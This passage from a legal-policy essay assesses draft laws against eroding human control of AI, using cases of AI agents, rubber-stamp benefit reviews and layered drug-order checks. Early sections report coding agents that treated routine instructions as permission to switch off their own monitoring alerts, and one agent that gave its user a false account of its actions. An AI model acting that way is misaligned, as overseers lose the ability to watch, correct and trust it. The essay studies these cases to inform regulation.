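Version B probably does not apply, because no specific law assigns a person the decision to keep these alerts running, and the security team could turn them back on once it noticed. A court that read the first element narrowly to keep the ban clear would exclude this case, just as the Supreme Court excluded some secret self-dealing when it narrowed the honest-services law in *Skilling*. The agency could not bring the case back under the ban by writing a rule under Version C, because judges now decide for themselves what a statute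 covers.

The ban should also make clear that "reverse" means only that a person can replace the decision with a different one. *Regulating AI Agents* criticizes Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or undo what it does. An agent that has emailed a customer list to a stranger, for example, cannot get it back. If "reverse" meant undoing every effect, the ban would require the impossible, which is the defect that *Vagueness as Impossibility* finds in most of the laws the Court has struck down.

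Version C's knowledge requirement creates another problem here. The user asked the second agent what it had done and received a false answer, or at least had one on record. A company that relied on its agents' own reports could claim it had no reason to know. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that enforcement depends on evidence of who was responsible, what authority they had and what the agent did, and that this evidence must still exist after the agent has finished. A duty to keep such records would stop a company from benefiting from not checking what its agents did.

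A specific rule would handle this case better than any of the three versions. It would bar any agent from holding permission to change or switch off the tools that monitor it. An engineer could check for this in the agent's list of permissions before it starts work. The rule resembles the narrow order about unauthorized programs that the Eleventh Circuit suggested the FTC might have obtained against LabMD.

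The rule would also help the agents themselves. Both of OpenAI's agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. A developer could put the rule into the agents' standing instructions, but Version A's "unreasonably" would leave them with the same question. Kolt and colleagues describe designing AI to follow the law as a "lower bound" on safety and do not regard it as a substitute for regulating the companies.

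### A benefits office that approves in seconds

A state hires a contractor to run a system that recommends who should get food assistance. State law requires a caseworker to make the decision. The system makes 200,000 recommendations a year. Caseworkers spend about 15 seconds on each and accept 99.8 percent. The notice question concerns the contractor rather than the state, because the Supreme Court held in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that a state is not a "person" protected by the Due Process Clause.

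The contractor could truthfully say that a human makes every decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes AI developers for commonly offering a "human in the loop" as reassurance without examining closely enough what the human does. But the acceptance rate proves little by itself, because a system that is right 99.8 percent of the time deserves that much agreement. Under Version A, the contractor would know exactly how long the reviews took but not whether 15 seconds was too short to be legal. California's ban on "materially detrimental" uses of children's data had the same defect.

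Version B applies when people have lost their power over the decision, and "power" could mean either authority or ability. The caseworkers still have the authority to refuse a recommendation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. Article 14 also lists what overseers need for this, including understanding the system's limits and being aware of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine.

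Training may not be enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, with and without AI help. The clinicians were trained and had full authority to disagree with the AI, yet the researchers attributed 45.5 percent of the errors made with AI help to automation bias.

The contractor can measure caseworkers' ability to catch errors by planting some. Suppose it slips 100 wrong recommendations into the queue and caseworkers catch 5 of them, but catch 70 when they spend ten minutes on each file. If the system is wrong in 2 percent of real cases, it makes 4,000 mistakes a year. Quick review catches 200 of these and slow review would catch 2,800, so quick review misses 2,600 more. If each mistake costs an applicant $900, the extra harm is $2.34 million. Quick review saves about 32,500 hours of work, worth $1.46 million at $45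 an hour. The harm outweighs the saving, so the practice fails the third element.

Suppose the contractor improves the system until it is wrong in only 1 percent of cases. The extra harm falls to $1.17 million, less than the $1.46 million saving, so the same 15-second review becomes lawful. This is a serious weakness in Version B, because if the only value of human control is the mistakes that people catch, the ban gets weaker as AI gets better and would eventually allow the office to do without its caseworkers. A legislature that values control for other reasons, such as being able to change how the office decides, has to name those reasons in the statute.

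The contractor might also argue that applicants can restore human control by appealing to a hearing officer. Judge Mehta answered a similar argument about default search engines by examining how the arrangement worked in practice, and the word "practical" in Version B supports the same approach. The right to a hearing may not restore much control if hardly anyone appeals or if hearing officers rely on the same system. Few people would appeal a mistaken approval.

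*Vagueness as Impossibility* describes a 1927 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an antitrust law that banned restraints of trade but excused those needed to earn a "reasonable profit". The third element's exception for outweighing benefits could look equally hard to apply. But the antitrust law carried criminal liability, and the Third Circuit upheld a similar comparison of costs and benefits in Wyndham's civil case.

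Version C works best here. The contractor would know from its own logs about the 15-second reviews and the results of the planted errors, which are the facts the test depends on, just as the dairy knew it was selling below cost. The agency could then publish a rule requiring reviewers to catch, say, at least half of planted errors, and seek penalties from contractors that ignored it.

The stakes can be high in such offices. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme in connection with human involvement in government. The scheme used automated income averaging to demand repayments that many welfare recipients did not owe. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the EU AI Act's duties for a main group of high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but a later law postponed them to December 2027. Until then, contracts may be the only thing that determines whether these offices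 have a real human fallback.

### Six firms and one missing check each

An order for a dangerous drug passes through six companies between the clinic and the patient. Each has an employee who catches 80 percent of the bad orders that reach it. All six also use AI systems that share a fault, so the systems together miss 100,000 bad orders a year that only people can catch. With *n* human checks in place, 100,000 × 0.2<sup>*n*</sup> of those orders reach patients:

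| Human checks left | Bad orders that reach patients each year |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 160 |
| 3 | 800 |
| 2 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 |

The first company to remove its check adds about 26 bad orders a year, and the last adds 80,000, although both remove the same kind of check and save about the same amount of money. The harm a company does depends mostly on what the other five have done, which it may have no way to find out.

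Version A would therefore make liability depend on facts that a company could not practically know, as Kentucky's "real value" standard did in *International Harvester*. Unlike in the Kentucky case, the facts under Version A are real, and a company could ask the others about them. But their answers might be wrong or out of date by the following month.

Version B protects only one of the six checks, the pharmacist's review of a prescription, which state law typically requires. The pharmacy would have fair notice that it could not reduce this review to a formality. The other five companies could legally drop their checks, leaving the pharmacist as the only safeguard and letting 20,000 bad orders through each year. Removing the words "that the law assigns to people" would bring all six companies under the ban, but the first few to drop their checks could still show that their savings outweighed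 the small harm each had added.

An agency could solve the problem by requiring each company to report before removing a human check. The agency could then publish how many checks remained and forbid any removal that would leave fewer than three, so each company could look up whether it was allowed to remove one. But this would be a rule for a whole industry, and after *West Virginia v. EPA* the agency would need clear permission from Congress to make it, which Version C does not give.

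### How long a usable test has taken

Version C gives the agency 12 months to publish guidance. American agencies and courts have usually needed far longer to turn a broad term into a test that businesses could use:

| Term | Starting point | Usable test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint of trade | Sherman Act, 1890 | Rule of reason, 1911 | 21 |
| Monopolization | Sherman Act, 1890 | Two elements, 1966; order of proof, 2001 | 76 or 111 |
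| Unfair acts or practices | Wheeler-Lea Act, 1938 | FTC letter, 1980; statute, 1994 | 42 or 56 |
| Unfair data security | Statutory unfairness test, 1994 | *Wyndham*, 2015 | 21 |

The choice of dates affects these figures. Counting "unfair" from 1914 would add 24 years. The FTC began bringing unfairness cases over data security only around 2005, however, so the active part of that process took about ten years. Some critics would say the law of unfairness is still unfinished. Szóka (2022), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argued that four decades after the 1980 letter, courts had explained little about the test's basic elements.

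AI is changing much faster than oil refining or trading stamps did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how quickly Anthropic is improving its Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main result, that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

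*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the team includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted details that might help competitors.

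If AI advanced at twice its earlier pace, a period as long as the ten years of data security cases would bring 20 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. At 1.4 times the pace, it would bring 14 years' worth. Even if the agency had to issue guidance within 12 months, the doubled pace would bring about two years' worth of progress in that time, so its examples could be out of date when it published them.

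Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the people who build AI may be speeding up even more than the models. A model's capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

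Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls the figure very uncertain. It is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. If it is right, then while an agency spends a year writing a rule, the researchers it regulates do about ten years' work.

METR's estimate does not measure how fast people outside the labs give up control. A benefits office has to buy a system, install it and reorganize its staff, and those steps won't necessarily go twice as fast when models improve twice as fast. There is probably more time to address the loss of control in a benefits office than to address agents that weaken their own monitoring, since those agents already work inside the companies where progress is fastest.

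### Whether control can be lost before the law is ready

Some losses would be hard to undo even after a court ruled against them. Suppose an office has 40 caseworkers who can decide a case without the AI system, a fifth of them leave each year, and the office trains no replacements. After one year, when the guidance is due, 32 remain. After four years, which is how long the Google search case took from lawsuit to ruling, 16 remain. After ten years there are four, and after 21 there is probably nobody. A court could order the office to train more people, but eventually no one would be left to teach them.

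*The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies two remedies against a dangerous AI capability that a company has already built. Courts can order the company to destroy the model or to stop using it. An outsider cannot easily confirm that a model is gone, because people can copy its weights, the numbers that make it work, very quickly, and further training can disguise a copy. Courts therefore have to rely on the company's sworn statement that it has obeyed. Both remedies also apply only after a company has put a system into use.

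Kulveit and colleagues worry that the public could lose the means to demand enforcement at all, and that no single order could reverse that loss. The skills example shows that waiting does harm, even if parts of their argument are wrong.

The protections in Version C make that drawback worse, because a company pays no penalty for anything it does before a rule covers it. It could let its last trained reviewers go in the first year and face only a later order to hire some. Congress could keep the limit on penalties but require companies, until the agency publishes its first rules, to ask the agency before removing the last working means of stopping a covered system or letting their last trained reviewers go.

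### When the agency and courts use AI too

The officials who fill in the law could lose control of it to AI. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) predicts that AI agents will increasingly write, interpret and enforce law. In this account, AI agents could reshape legal doctrine, which could also become more centralized and brittle. Kolt also expects AI to strengthen legal institutions in some ways, such as by improving enforcement, and hopes that people and AI systems can shape the law together while preserving human agency.

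Version C would push its agency in this direction. If companies sent in 10,000 questions a year and 25 lawyers answered them, each lawyer would have about four and a half hours per question, including research. The obvious way to meet the 60-day deadline would be to have an AI system draft the answers and a lawyer approve them. As the drafts improved, the lawyers might well spend less time on each, until they were working like the caseworkers in the benefits office.

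Judges are a partial safeguard because they no longer have to accept an agency's reading of a statute. But they see only the disputes that someone brings to them, and a company that likes the agency's reading has no reason to sue. Judges' clerks may also use similar AI systems.

Congress could reduce the risk by also applying the ban to the agency and testing its lawyers with planted errors. It could let AI help with questions the agency has already answered but require a named official to decide every new question of interpretation, though this would delay answers to the hardest questions.

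People can also lose control because they lack information. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data, but not unrestricted access to its systems. An agency that could see only what a company chose to disclose would struggle to write good rules, even with a large legal staff. It would need the power to demand records, as the FTC has.

### Broad, precise or both

The FTC chairman prefers to try existing law on AI agents first, which is in effect a defence of broad drafting, since consumer protection law relies on words like "unfair". The best argument for broad drafting is still the one the Senate committee made in 1914, that nobody can list the conduct in advance. A legislature writing in 2025 is unlikely to have thought to forbid an agent from treating an instruction about Slack messages as permission to silence its alerts. A broad ban is also fairly safe if a first offender faces nothing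 worse than an order to stop.

Colorado's repeal of its duty of reasonable care counts against relying on a broad duty alone. A ban on eroding human control would be just as open to attack before its first cases, and during that time it would have to keep up with the fastest changes in AI.

Szóka makes the case for precision, though in writing about data rules and discrimination rather than human control. Szóka argues that Congress should make choices of great economic and political importance, and that the FTC should make unfairness rules only about clear injuries to people's money, safety or health. Szóka would leave more subjective harms to individual cases, perhaps with a policy statement that the public could comment on first. By that reasoning, Congress should decide for itself which losses of human control to forbid, because such losses have no standard measure and could affect most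 of the economy. Companies can also obey a precise rule from the first day, and the government can attach serious penalties to it.

Even a precise rule may not be enforced quickly. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. That is much more exact than "unreasonably erodes", yet Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold when the company was saying only that it might be about to cross it. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

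METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The disagreement was mostly about evidence and judgment, so clearer wording could not have settled it.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) come closest to recommending a broad ban with early binding rules. They propose that regulators of the most capable AI models start with high-level principles, closely monitor how developers apply them and urgently build their own expertise. The law would become more rule-based over time, though some requirements could be rules from the start. They explain that specific rules are easier to enforce but can go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

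Schuett and colleagues base their advice on the assumptions that developers know more than regulators about how to make AI safe and that they can cope with legal uncertainty. These assumptions hold for only some of the three cases. Both are reasonable for OpenAI, but a contractor that runs a benefits system for one state may be much less able to cope with uncertainty, and the agency may already know how to test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators who reject their assumptions might prefer more rules.

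The combined approach would work best if Congress put the first rules in the statute itself. It could forbid AI agents to control their own monitoring, require offices to test their reviewers with planted errors, and require companies to report before removing a human check from a chain like the six drug firms'. Penalties for breaking these rules could apply immediately. Version B would cover new conduct, but until the agency published a rule, the only remedy would be an order to stop. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a new president can quickly replace the commissioners who write an agency's rules, but rules in a statute last until Congress changes them.

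This approach also has drawbacks. Lobbyists would fight over each rule before the bill passed, and companies would learn exactly what the law allowed. The rules might also be wrong. If Congress required three human checks but five were needed to catch the systems' shared fault, companies that kept three would obey the law while hundreds of bad orders reached patients.
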